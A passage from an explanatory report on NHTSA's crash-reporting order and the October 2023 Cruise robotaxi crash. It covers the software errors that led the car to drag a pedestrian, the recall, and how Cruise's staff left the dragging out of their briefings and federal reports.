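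The Alliance also objected to the definition of notice, which, read literally, covered a production-line worker who saw a news story about a crash at lunch. The group proposed counting notice only when it reached staff whose job was to receive such information, and exempting companies from reporting what was already in the press. NHTSA adopted neither proposal. A narrower definition would have been easier to follow, but it would also have let a company avoid reporting by keeping news of a crash from those staff.

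The last major complaint was about duplicate reports. The Alliance pointed out that if a car had a camera from one supplier, a radar from another and processors from a third, NHTSA could receive four reports on the same crash. Industry groups suggested that one company could file for the others. NHTSA answered that companies might learn different things about a crash, or learn them at different times. It also worried that if one company filed for another and left out something the other knew, it would be hard to say which had broken the rule. The change would have saved little work anyway, since the companies would still have had to gather and compare their information before one of them filled in the one-page form.

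### What the two amendments changed

NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) took effect on August 12, 2021, six weeks after the original. It moved filing from a PDF form on the agency's recalls site to a new web portal, but did not change which crashes companies had to report or what information they had to include.

The second amendment took effect on May 15, 2023, and extended the deadline for reporting a crash with an air bag deployment or a towed car from one day to five. NHTSA had agreed that one day was too short and announced the change in December 2021, but the written deadline stayed the same for almost a year and a half. Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, say the amendment combined changes the industry had sought with practices NHTSA already followed. Some developers had complained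 that a tow was a poor sign of severity, because companies had self-driving cars towed for reasons unrelated to the damage.

Under the amendment, a manufacturer had to report a crash involving its vehicle or equipment even if another company was operating the car. A company that learned of a crash only from another company's report to NHTSA, and had nothing to add, did not have to file its own. The amended order also set out how to correct errors and stated explicitly that every company on the list had to file something every month. NHTSA kept the requirement to report minor ADS crashes, although the Alliance had asked it to limit reporting to crashes with serious damage or injury.

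### The first public data, June 2022

NHTSA published the first data from the order in June 2022. Over roughly ten months, companies had reported 392 crashes involving Level 2 driver assistance and 130 involving an ADS. Because of the order's design, these counts don't show that the self-driving cars did better, and dividing each count by a guess at the number of vehicles doesn't give a valid crash rate.

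The counts of Level 2 and automated driving system (ADS) crashes measure different things. A company had to report a Level 2 crash only if it was serious enough for a one-day or five-day report, but it had to report an ADS crash even if the only damage was a scratched bumper. In December 2021, NHTSA forecast 350 initial reports on ADS crashes a year, including 200 monthly reports on minor crashes. So four in every seven would concern crashes that the manufacturer of a Level 2 car would not have had to report.

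Companies also differ in how much they know about crashes. An ADS operator gets crash data from its own cars, while a carmaker often depends on owners of Level 2 cars, who may not remember whether the system was on. A manufacturer whose cars send crash data automatically will report more crashes than a rival whose cars do not, even if its system is just as safe. NHTSA's *SGO 2021-01 Data Element Definitions*, the guide to the published files, warns that access to crash data may affect reporting.

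NHTSA's forecasts show how little anyone knew about Level 2 crashes. For ADS, it first estimated about 200 crashes a year, based on the 105 that companies had reported to California in 2019 and an assumption that half of the country's testing took place there. After five months of reports, it raised the estimate to 350. For Level 2, it first estimated 3,400 reports a year, which it called a high-end figure, and later cut this to 1,000. The lower number could mean that there were fewer serious crashes than NHTSA had feared, or that manufacturers never heard about many of them, and the reports are not enough to tell which.

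Even a complete count would not give a crash rate, because the order did not require companies to report how many miles their fleets drove with the system on. The published files can also contain several reports of one crash, so counting rows gives too high a total. The Alliance warned about this in 2021 and asked NHTSA not to release any totals until it had clarified the definition of notice.

The files are better suited to finding individual crashes and patterns that deserve a closer look, which is what NHTSA designed the order to do. According to Walters and Watkins, NHTSA used the reports to encourage several voluntary recalls of ADS equipment. That use depends on the quality of each report, and NHTSA warns in its guide that the data may be incomplete or unverified. To check a narrative, NHTSA has to ask the company for evidence. It found the omission in Cruise's reports only after requesting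 and watching the video of the crash.

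## The crash of October 2, 2023

By the summer of 2023 Cruise was running driverless cars in San Francisco day and night, but it could charge for rides only in parts of the city and only from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. On August 10 the CPUC voted 3 to 1 to remove both limits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). Free driverless rides were already legal across the city, so the vote mainly gave Cruise a commercial reason to add cars. Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023) reported that Cruise had told the commission it ran 300 cars at night and 100 by day.

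### The city's complaints and the fleet cut

San Francisco had opposed the expansion since January. Its first protest relied on 92 unplanned stops, most by Cruise cars, reported through 911 calls in the last seven months of 2022. By June 2023 the city had logged almost 600 incidents in which driverless cars got in the way on its streets, and by August firefighters had written 55 reports of interference with emergency work. The City of San Francisco's *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19145* (2023) describes cars that blocked fire stations, held up engines on their way to a fire, and touched or nearly touched hoses.

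Cruise counted 177 cases in which it had to send staff to retrieve a car, with an average response time of 14 minutes. The city objected that this count left out every car that Cruise had moved remotely. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, told the *Washington Post* that critics were talking about "a 15-minute traffic delay". The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, had testified that a fire can double in size in one minute.

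The CPUC acknowledged these problems but attached no conditions to the permit. Its *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) gives the procedural reason: a protest could not reopen an earlier decision or rest purely on policy objections, so staff treated the city's filing as a comment. Cruise had argued that its cars' technical performance was a matter for the DMV. The CPUC did not require Cruise to report incidents of this kind, which was one of the city's complaints when it asked for a rehearing in September.

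The day after the vote, about ten Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach neighborhood and blocked traffic for 20 minutes. Cruise blamed wireless connectivity, according to InsideEVs' *Cruise Robotaxi Collides With San Francisco Fire Truck, One Injured*. A few days later, another car drove into wet concrete. On the night of August 17, a Cruise car and a fire engine with its lights and sirens on collided at an intersection, injuring the car's passenger.

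Cruise and the city described that collision differently. Cruise announced that an emergency vehicle had struck its car, which had entered the intersection on a green light. Fox Business' *Cruise robotaxi crashes into firetruck in San Francisco* also reports the company's explanation that buildings had blocked the view and that the engine was in the oncoming lane. The city told the CPUC that the Cruise car had failed to yield, as the law required, and had hit the engine. Both accounts can be accurate, because a car with a green light must still yield to an emergency vehicle using its siren, but each omits the fact that matters most to the other side.

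On August 18 the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. In a statement published by Mission Local, the department reserved the right to suspend or revoke Cruise's permits if it found an unreasonable risk to the public.

### The crash, second by second

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) and NHTSA's *Consent Order* give short accounts of the crash. The detailed timings come from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) released a redacted version of Exponent's report as an appendix to a law firm's report on the company's dealings with regulators. Exponent worked from data that Cruise supplied and did not assess the company's safety practices as a whole. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines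 the timelines in the Exponent and law firm reports. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is more critical of the car's driving than Exponent is.

At 9:29 p.m. an empty, driverless Cruise car, a Chevrolet Bolt, was waiting at a red light on the north side of Market Street. A human-driven Nissan Sentra was in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars accelerated across Market Street toward the crosswalk on the far side, and a woman stepped into that crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking and later fled. She tumbled over the Nissan's hood and roof and fell into the path of the Cruise car.

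Times in the table are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car touched her. Koopman read the first two speeds from Exponent's graph, and the rest are Exponent's figures.

| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | about 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
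| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The ADS sends its first braking and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The pullover maneuver begins | rising, to 7.7 mph at most |
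| 3.8 | Traction control activates as her body resists the car's motion | moving |
| 5.8 | The ADS registers a fault and begins to stop the car | moving |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet farther on | 0 |

The DMV wrote that the car "initiated a hard-braking maneuver", and Cruise later told NHTSA that the car had braked aggressively. Nearly all of that braking came after the impact. The car had slowed by only half a mile per hour before then, so it hit the woman at close to the highest speed it had reached.

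According to the official accounts, the car stopped completely and then moved again. The stop lasted about a twentieth of a second, far too short for someone in a remote control room to intervene. The woman survived, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

### Why the car moved again

The software did not detect the woman pinned underneath the car, which is the usual short explanation and the one *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) gives. It does not explain why the car moved, because the ADS had registered that it had hit something and could have stayed where it was.

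The ADS's collision detection subsystem was designed to register a contact and choose the car's response based on what the car had hit, on which side and how severely. It treated anything other than a motor vehicle or a similarly large object as a vulnerable road user. The ADS had been losing track of the woman since the Nissan hit her, and it last correctly identified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. Exponent found that this did not affect the choice of response, because the car responded to an unidentified object the same way it responded to a person.

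The ADS classified the frontal collision as a side impact. To locate an impact, the subsystem looked up where the ADS had placed nearby objects just before it. These positions came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that the lidars registered only one raised leg, bent out toward the next lane. The ADS therefore placed her beside the car.

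For a frontal collision with a person, the programmed response would have been an emergency stop, after which the car stays put. For a side impact, it was an "outermost lane stop", the pullover maneuver, in which the car moves to the edge of the road. The car was already in the outermost lane, which should have satisfied the rule. But there was a second error: Cruise's digital map had the edge of the lane labeled wrongly, so the ADS calculated that it still had to move over. It seems that the car would have stayed still if either the type of collision or the edge of the lane had been identified correctly.

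Pulling over after a collision is a reasonable default. A car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second crash, and it blocks the traffic behind it, which was San Francisco's main complaint about Cruise. The software dates from October 2021, so Cruise did not add the maneuver in response to the complaints of summer 2023. Engineers call the goal a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, nothing guarantees that the stop is the least risky option. After a scrape with another car, it probably is. After a collision with a person, pulling over is safe only if the person's location is known, and the ADS moved off without accounting for a pedestrian it had been tracking a few seconds earlier.

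A wide-angle camera on the car's left side had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view from the impact to the final stop. The ADS briefly detected her legs but never identified or tracked them. Her body was under the car and held it back until the left rear wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the other wheels. The ADS treated the mismatch as a vehicle malfunction and stopped the car. Without the mismatch, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet, according to the law firm's inquiry.

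Exponent found no failure in the sensors, computers or other hardware, and no software fault of the kind that maintenance records would show. The software ran as Cruise had written it, but it had the wrong locations for the woman and the lane edge. The car had flagged its right front camera for recalibration that morning. Cruise then cleaned the sensors and ran calibration tests, which confirmed that the problem was solved.

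Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona could not prevent the dragging either. The car sent them a three-second video of the collision, and they connected to its cameras within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. In a second paper, Koopman (2024) argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging if its cars had waited for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian, or if it had kept safety drivers in them. The timings support the first suggestion, because staff connected so quickly that the wait would have been short, even if they had needed a minute or two to look around.

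### What a human driver could have avoided

Exponent assessed the first impact separately from the dragging, and concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. It estimated that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and that braking to a stop from that speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. A driver would therefore have needed at least 3.1 seconds to stop, but the Nissan had hit her only 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did.

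Adding the two times overstates how long a driver needed, because a braking car covers less ground than one at constant speed. Exponent calculated that the Cruise car would have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had braked 0.78 seconds before contact. By that standard, a driver had about 2.1 seconds to react after the Nissan hit her, which is just inside the range Exponent gave. A quick and attentive driver might have avoided her, but most would still have been too slow and some would not have noticed the first collision, so "probably" is fair.

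The ADS's cameras captured the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. If the ADS had started braking then, the car would have stopped more than 50 feet short of where it hit her. Exponent wrote that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the ADS had reacted to the Nissan's impact, but its own stopping figures do not support that. Koopman claims that the car could have avoided her by reacting the moment she entered its lane. This is true only if detection is instantaneous, because she landed there at the last moment when braking could have prevented the collision. Braking between that moment and the actual command, half a second later, could have made the impact less severe.

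Koopman's more important criticism concerns the seconds before anyone was hurt. While the woman was crossing its lane, the Cruise car sped up by 8 miles per hour because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. The prediction was right, but California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a car that had done so would have been farther back when she fell. The ADS could also have foreseen the Nissan's collision with her from its data. About 4.8 seconds before contact, its predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a crash between them, but it checked those paths only for conflicts with its own.

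Cruise's staff thought it unrealistic to expect a car to anticipate this sequence of events, and one called it an "insane hypothetical". Their view may be fair for the woman's exact path over the Nissan, but it is less convincing for the general danger of a person stranded in a traffic lane. Exponent itself listed the car's failure to anticipate that she might enter its lane as a contributing factor. This does not make Cruise the main cause of the first impact. The police cited both the woman and the Nissan's driver for traffic violations and found the driver most at fault.

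On the dragging, Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". Exponent had no reason to be harsh on its paying client, and the conclusion does not depend on an estimate of reaction times.

### The recall

After the DMV suspended its driverless permits on October 24, Cruise stopped its whole driverless fleet on October 26. It then recalled the collision detection subsystem in 950 units of its driverless software, in a *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) that NHTSA dates November 7. The defective subsystem could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it.

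Cruise had spent about three weeks searching its past driving data and running simulations to find out how often such a crash might happen. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates one collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven a little over five million miles by then. If the true rate were one in 10 million miles, the chance of at least one such crash would have been about 40%, and at one in 100 million, about 5%. One crash is not enough to determine the rate, but it fits the higher rate better.

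The remedy was a software update to the subsystem, and Cruise said an updated car would have remained stationary on October 2. It did not publish how the new version located an impact. Cruise had no customers to notify because it and General Motors owned every car. It installed the update in its test cars with safety drivers, which were still on the road, and promised to install it in the driverless cars before they returned to the road. It also said more recalls were likely, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

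The fix dealt only with what the car did after a collision. A separate NHTSA investigation, opened on October 16, covered how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians before a collision. The agency opened it after two crash reports under the General Order and two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise identified 1,113 incidents that involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five were collisions, and three of those caused injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the person.

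The law firm had described the October 2 crash as the first to injure a pedestrian in more than five million miles, a figure it took from a Cruise blog post. NHTSA gives no dates for the other two injuries, so they may have come later, or Cruise may have counted differently. The agency closed the investigation on January 14, 2025, because the recall addressed the cars' behavior after a collision and Cruise no longer had any cars on public roads. It made no finding on whether the cars had driven cautiously enough around pedestrians.

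## What Cruise told regulators, October and November 2023

By 7 a.m. on October 3, less than ten hours after the crash, Cruise's senior leaders had discussed how their car kept driving with a woman underneath it. Cruise did not describe this in a federal crash report until November 3. In between, NHTSA, the DMV, the CPUC, San Francisco's officials and the press each got a different version of events. Some of them got a video that showed the dragging, without an explanation.

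Most of the detail here comes from a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise, its holding company and General Motors hired jointly on October 25, the day after the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It finished the report on January 24, 2024, and Cruise filed it with the CPUC the next day. The lawyers interviewed no regulators, so they reconstructed every meeting from the memories, notes and messages of Cruise's people. Because they were working for the company whose honesty was in question, the many parts of the report that embarrassed Cruise are easier to believe than the parts that excuse it.

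### What Cruise knew by the morning

Within three minutes of the crash, the car sent Cruise a 14-second clip that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but not the pullover maneuver. The fire department's first statement mentioned only an autonomous vehicle, and early news stories blamed Cruise. The company opened an online "war room" that night, and more than 200 employees joined it at some point. Its main work became correcting those stories. At 12:53 a.m. Cruise issued a statement blaming the Nissan's driver. Apart from one contractor's photographs, Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that anyone at the company knew of the dragging that night.

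That contractor had taken more than 100 photos and videos at the scene. He saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and his pictures showed the trail between that spot and the car. Cruise loaded the photos and videos into its incident database at 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 a.m. onward, but its logs don't show who looked at which pictures. The remote assistance staff in Arizona may also have known early. One operator told a Cruise colleague the following week that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel learned of this account only after Cruise's mass layoffs in December, and neither of the two operators gave the firm an interview. Fortune (2024) noted that the inquiry never established exactly what the remote staff saw.

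At 3:45 a.m., Cruise's director of systems integrity, an engineer who later presented the video to officials, told the 77 employees in the war room's chat that the car had stopped and then driven on for one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car at the time, and he replied that he believed so. The car's full 45-second recording from nine cameras had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28.

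More than 100 people joined a crisis meeting at 6:00 a.m., and the senior leadership met at 6:45. Both groups discussed the car's second movement. During the crisis meeting, the chief operating officer wrote to Vogt and five other leaders that the car had moved one to two vehicle lengths. Vogt replied by proposing a simulation of what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's position, which he thought "might be quite powerful", according to the technology blogger Luu's notes on the law firm's report.

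Some of the people who then briefed officials said they had not known about the dragging. The vice president for global government affairs was on the attendance list for the 6:00 meeting, but told Quinn Emanuel that she first noticed the car's second movement while showing the video to the mayor's adviser. The chief legal officer met the DMV's director in person at 11:30 and said he learned of the dragging only around noon. These statements are hard to check. Even if they are true, Cruise sent senior people to explain its worst crash without making sure they knew what had happened.

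### What each recipient learned

At every briefing on October 3, Cruise planned for staff to summarize the crash, play the 45-second recording (the "full video") and wait for questions. Employees called this letting the video speak for itself. The table shows what happened at each briefing, with times in Pacific Time.

| When | Recipient | What Cruise said or showed | Did it reveal the dragging? |
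|---|---|---|---|
| Oct. 3, from 12:53 a.m. | Press | A statement about the Nissan, and a 21-second clip ending before the Cruise car hit the woman | No |
| 8:28 a.m. | DMV | An emailed summary | No |
| 10:05 a.m. | Mayor's office | The full video, over a poor connection | Not in words; the adviser reportedly saw the car move again |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | A spoken summary and the full video, part of which did not play | No |
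| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and Highway Patrol | A spoken summary and a video | Not in words; the two sides dispute the video |
| About 12:30 p.m. | CPUC | A phone call | No |
| 1:40 p.m. | NHTSA | An upload of the full video | Yes, on video |
| 2:37 p.m. | NHTSA | The one-day report | No |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, several times | Yes, on video and in answers |
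| Oct. 11 | NHTSA | The ten-day report | No |
| Oct. 13 | DMV | An upload of the full video | Yes, on video |
| Oct. 19 | CPUC | Written answers and the full video | On video; the text mentioned only the pullover |
| Oct. 24 | Public | A blog post by Vogt | Yes, in words |
| Nov. 3 | NHTSA | An updated crash report | Yes, in words |

The NHTSA briefing is the best documented. When Cruise offered it early that morning, the agency emailed back the subjects it wanted covered. These included how the car had steered and changed speed before the crash and "following impact", and whether the ADS or the remote staff could tell that a pedestrian was trapped. Cruise's staff later argued that NHTSA could have asked more questions, but before the meeting the agency had already asked about the car's movement after the impact.

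Six employees prepared for the call at 9:05. They drafted an answer about why the car had moved after stopping, which the notes show a deputy general counsel calling the "biggest issue candidly". They considered ending the video early, but decided to show the full version because they did not want to "be accused of hiding the ball". The engineer then played it two or three times from his home computer, and it kept freezing or going blank. At least two people on the call recalled that he once paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody at Cruise mentioned the second movement. After the meeting, Cruise marked the prepared question about it "Not discussed".

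Two exchanges made Cruise's silence worse. A regulator asked whether the remote staff could detect that the pedestrian was trapped, and then whether the sensors could. The engineer answered yes both times, although the ADS had never identified her under the car. Someone also said that driving off with a person under the car would be the worst possible response, though attendees disagree about whether the engineer or the regulator said it first. The remark was probably about keeping the car still for the rescuers, but nobody from Cruise pointed out that the car had already driven with the pedestrian under it. Cruise's lawyers were worrying about the remark three weeks later, when they heard that the DMV might suspend the permits.

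The CPUC learned less than the other regulators. A Cruise manager phoned an analyst there and followed talking points that did not mention the car's second movement. He said he offered to play the full video and she declined, but she said in a sworn declaration that he made no such offer. Two internal messages from October, written before the CPUC accused Cruise of anything, support his version. On October 5 the commission asked Cruise for information by October 19, and Cruise answered on the last day. It wrote that the car had tried to reach a minimal risk condition "by pulling out of the lane", which was true, but did not mention that a person was under the car.

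The afternoon call with San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department was the only briefing that day in which the connection did not fail. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and the engineer replayed the video up to six times. Another official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees on the call were seeing the video for the first time, and one of them compared the second movement to a "jolt of lightning". This is good evidence that anyone who saw the whole video clearly would have asked about the second movement.

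Reporters never saw the whole video. Cruise's communications staff told them, as background, that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The car did stop, but only for about a twentieth of a second before it dragged the pedestrian. Staff wrote the line before they knew of the dragging. Senior leadership then decided at the 6:45 meeting to leave Cruise's public statement alone, partly because it feared losing credibility by editing it, and staff kept giving the line to reporters well into the afternoon. CNBC, ABC News and Engadget were among the outlets that published it in some form.

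On October 4, Aaron Peskin, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, told a *Forbes* reporter about the dragging. Cruise declined to comment, and *Forbes* published the story on October 6, apparently the first public report of it. Cruise dropped the "complete stop" line a week later, after one of its lawyers objected.

### The dispute over the DMV's video

The California DMV wrote in its suspension order that the footage it saw on October 3 ended with the car's first stop, and that Cruise did not disclose any later movement. The DMV said it learned of the movement from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video.

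All but one of the Cruise employees who attended the DMV meeting remembered showing the full video, and the other remembered the meeting as the DMV did. The engineer apologized to a colleague for "the bandwidth issues" at the end of the meeting, and his media player listed only the full video. But the meeting's agenda linked to a 12-second clip that stopped before the Cruise car hit the woman. A forensic check of the engineer's computer found that he had the full video and had shared his screen for over 20 minutes, but it did not establish which file he had played or how much of it.

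The DMV had asked for a longer recording, and on October 13 Cruise showed it a nine-minute version from six cameras that left out the clearest views of the impact and the pullover. An official objected that this was not the video the department had seen, and asked for "the 9 camera view". The objection appears to support Cruise's position, but it doesn't establish which recording the DMV had seen, because according to Luu's list of the recordings, the 12-second and 14-second clips also showed nine cameras.

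The 12-second clip ended too early to fit the DMV's description. A full video that froze at the first stop would fit, as would the 14-second clip, which included the impact but not the pullover. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise probably played, or tried to play, the full video, and that connection problems probably kept the regulators from seeing its ending. This is the most likely explanation, but the inquiry heard only one side. Cruise's staff also reported that on October 16 a DMV official privately told them he believed them about the video, but said the department had missed the ending because Cruise had not gone over it.

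Cruise could have prevented the dispute by saying in one sentence that the car had moved a second time with a person under it. Three attendees thought the engineer might have said that the car went to a "minimal risk condition", but that phrase would not have told anyone this. According to Luu's transcription, the deputy general counsel wrote to a colleague minutes after the meeting that her "bigger concern" was that no regulator had "really clued in" to the second movement. So at least one senior Cruise lawyer understood by lunchtime on October 3 that NHTSA and the DMV had missed it. NHTSA received the full video that afternoon, and the DMV received it ten days later.

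### The written reports

At 8:28 a.m. on October 3, Cruise's senior vice president of government affairs emailed the DMV's director a summary of the crash that left out the pullover maneuver and the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel. Cruise did not file an OL 316, the state's collision form, because the state required it only for test vehicles and this car was operating under a deployment permit. Cruise filed only an SR-1, a general accident form that collects insurance details and has no space for a narrative. The state's requirement for a full description therefore did not apply to the most serious crash in Cruise's history, and the DMV based its accusation that Cruise had misrepresented safety information on a meeting of about half an hour.

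The federal order did apply, and its form called for details from before, during and after the crash. Cruise had assigned a paralegal to write these reports, and he said he did not know about the dragging. He sent a draft at 11:30 a.m. on October 3 to the deputy general counsel, another lawyer and the communications director. Both lawyers had been on the NHTSA call that morning, and the deputy general counsel had discussed the second movement beforehand.

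The draft described the red light, the woman entering the crosswalk, the Nissan hitting her, the Cruise car hitting her after braking, the Nissan's driver leaving and the ambulance taking the woman away. It left out the pullover maneuver, and nobody discussed adding it. The reviewers changed the draft to say that she had passed "completely" through the Cruise car's lane and that the Nissan was "deflecting" her instead of "launching" her. They also removed a sentence saying the crash had not damaged the Cruise car. The deputy general counsel and the communications director approved the report, and the paralegal filed it at 2:37 p.m.

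NHTSA confirms in its consent order that Cruise had already sent it video from before, during and after the crash. According to Quinn Emanuel's timeline, Cruise uploaded the video 57 minutes before the report. NHTSA had asked for it that morning and sent an upload link as the briefing ended. Cruise promptly sent the complete recording, and NHTSA later told Cruise that it had learned of the second movement from the video.

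The ten-day report should have corrected the omission. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates, "in particular, any status on the ped". An employee who dealt with the police answered "unfortunately no", referring only to the pedestrian's medical condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions, found nothing new in the database and filed the same narrative, with a statement that there were no updates. *Forbes* had reported the dragging five days earlier. Cruise's rules did not require a lawyer to check a report that changed nothing.

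General Motors eventually pushed Cruise to correct the record and urged Cruise's chief legal officer to read the first report. After reading it, the chief legal officer told staff on November 1 to be "complete and accurate". One of the lawyers who had reviewed the first report thought the crash report did not need to mention the dragging, because Cruise was about to describe it in its recall filing, but the chief legal officer overruled him. In its November 3 report, Cruise stated that the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward, rather than remaining stationary".

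### How accurate sentences made a false report

Nearly every statement in the one-day report was true. The Nissan hit the woman first, its driver fled, and the Cruise car then hit her. The claim that the car "braked aggressively but, shortly thereafter, made contact" is misleading, because nearly all of the braking came after the impact. The report would still have been false if Cruise had corrected that sentence.

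Suppose a medical form asks how a patient was injured and what treatment she received, and the doctor describes the injury correctly but leaves out that he operated on the wrong leg. Everything he wrote is true, but a reader will conclude that nothing went wrong in the treatment, because the form asked about it. Similarly, anyone who read Cruise's narrative as a full answer would have concluded that the car hit the woman and stayed where it was, and would have had no reason to look for the defect that later led Cruise to issue a recall.

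In late October, Cruise's lawyers drafted a defense of the report for an employee meeting, but the company never used it. They argued that the purpose of the reports was to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred, and that Cruise had already shown the agency the full video. The first point conflicts with the wording of the form. It also doesn't explain why a mere notice needed three sentences about the pedestrian's route and an edit to the word "launching". The second point is partly right, because the video showed the investigators who watched it what had happened. But the order also required a written description, which NHTSA publishes for everyone else unless the company asks to withhold it.

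In November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced a deferred prosecution agreement in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors also wrote that leaving out the dragging made the report "inaccurate and incomplete in light of NHTSA's requirements". The facts that Cruise admitted closely match NHTSA's account. The prosecutors accepted that employees had tried to show NHTSA the dragging on video and that technical difficulties had stopped that portion from playing. They noted that NHTSA received the video the same day, but did not say that it arrived before the report. Their case concerned the written record and Cruise's failure to correct it.

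### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators and a basic misunderstanding of what Cruise owed the government and the public. It found that Cruise had no "captain of the ship". Different teams prepared separately for each agency, senior executives missed important meetings, and nobody brought the teams together afterward to compare what the officials had asked. If the teams had compared notes, they would have noticed that only one group had raised the dragging. Vogt and the chief operating officer closed the war room less than a day after the crash.

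The firm concluded that the evidence "to date" did not establish that employees had tried to mislead regulators. It reasoned, sensibly, that Cruise was unlikely to have planned to hide the dragging from the DMV while sending the recording to NHTSA and playing it for the city, since agencies talk to each other. News coverage such as OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reported the firm's conclusion alongside the criticism that staff stayed silent when the video froze.

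The city briefing is weaker evidence of good faith than the firm suggests. Some of Cruise's government affairs staff had not wanted to show the transport agency any video, because they feared a leak. The colleagues who argued for showing the full video had not yet watched it and did not know that it showed the dragging, so their choice is little indication of whether Cruise meant to disclose it. The NHTSA briefing is better evidence, because the people who chose the full video for that meeting knew that it ended with the dragging.

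Some evidence suggests otherwise. Two employees told Quinn Emanuel they had heard that a participant in the DMV meeting expressed relief afterward, with remarks such as "we dodged a bullet", but those accounts are secondhand. The deputy general counsel's message is harder to dismiss, because she wrote it that same day, more than two hours before Cruise filed a report that she was responsible for approving. The message rules out simple ignorance as the explanation for that report, even if ignorance explains the paralegal's draft. It does not prove that she meant to deceive anyone, and she may have expected NHTSA to raise the matter once it saw the video.

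Prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to NHTSA "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. Under the agreement, Cruise admitted the charge and accepted responsibility. The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's broad finding about intent. For the one-day report, the admission should carry more weight, because the prosecutors had the law firm's findings, interviews with witnesses and some of Cruise's privileged documents. They could also question NHTSA's staff, which the law firm had not done. In January 2024, Cruise had described the finding more narrowly, as one about its "oral briefings on October 3". That narrower finding does not conflict with the admission, because the charge concerned only the written report.

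The admission is also limited evidence of intent. Cruise made it in a settlement that avoided a trial, so no court tested it. Cruise had an obvious reason to accept a charge that prosecutors would later drop if it met the settlement's terms. And an intent to "influence" an investigation is broader than an intent to hide something from it permanently. It could include trying to keep the agency's attention on the Nissan, which Cruise's messages from that night and the next morning show its leaders doing.

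According to NHTSA's consent order, Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and found four others that needed more detail about what its ADS had done, all from low-speed crashes without severe injuries. This suggests that Cruise habitually included too little in its narratives about the car's part in a crash. That makes it less likely that Cruise had a special plan to withhold details of the October 3 crash, but it also gave NHTSA more reason to doubt Cruise's reports.

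The evidence makes a company-wide plan to conceal the dragging unlikely. It is more likely that people who knew about the dragging decided not to mention it unless a regulator did, and that the written report then left it out too. Luu thinks such conduct is normal at technology companies and Cruise was probably more open than most large ones would have been. That may be true, but most of those companies are not legally required to describe how their products injure people. Prosecutors did not say in their announcement which employees intended to influence the investigation, only that those the company identified as responsible no longer worked there.

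## The penalties, October 2023 to November 2024

Four government bodies acted against Cruise over the crash or its account of it, and only the federal prosecutors' criminal charge depended on Cruise's intent. The California DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. The CPUC, NHTSA and federal prosecutors then settled with Cruise, in that order. Cruise agreed to pay a total of $2,112,500 and take on new duties.

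| Action | Date | Legal ground | Payment | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
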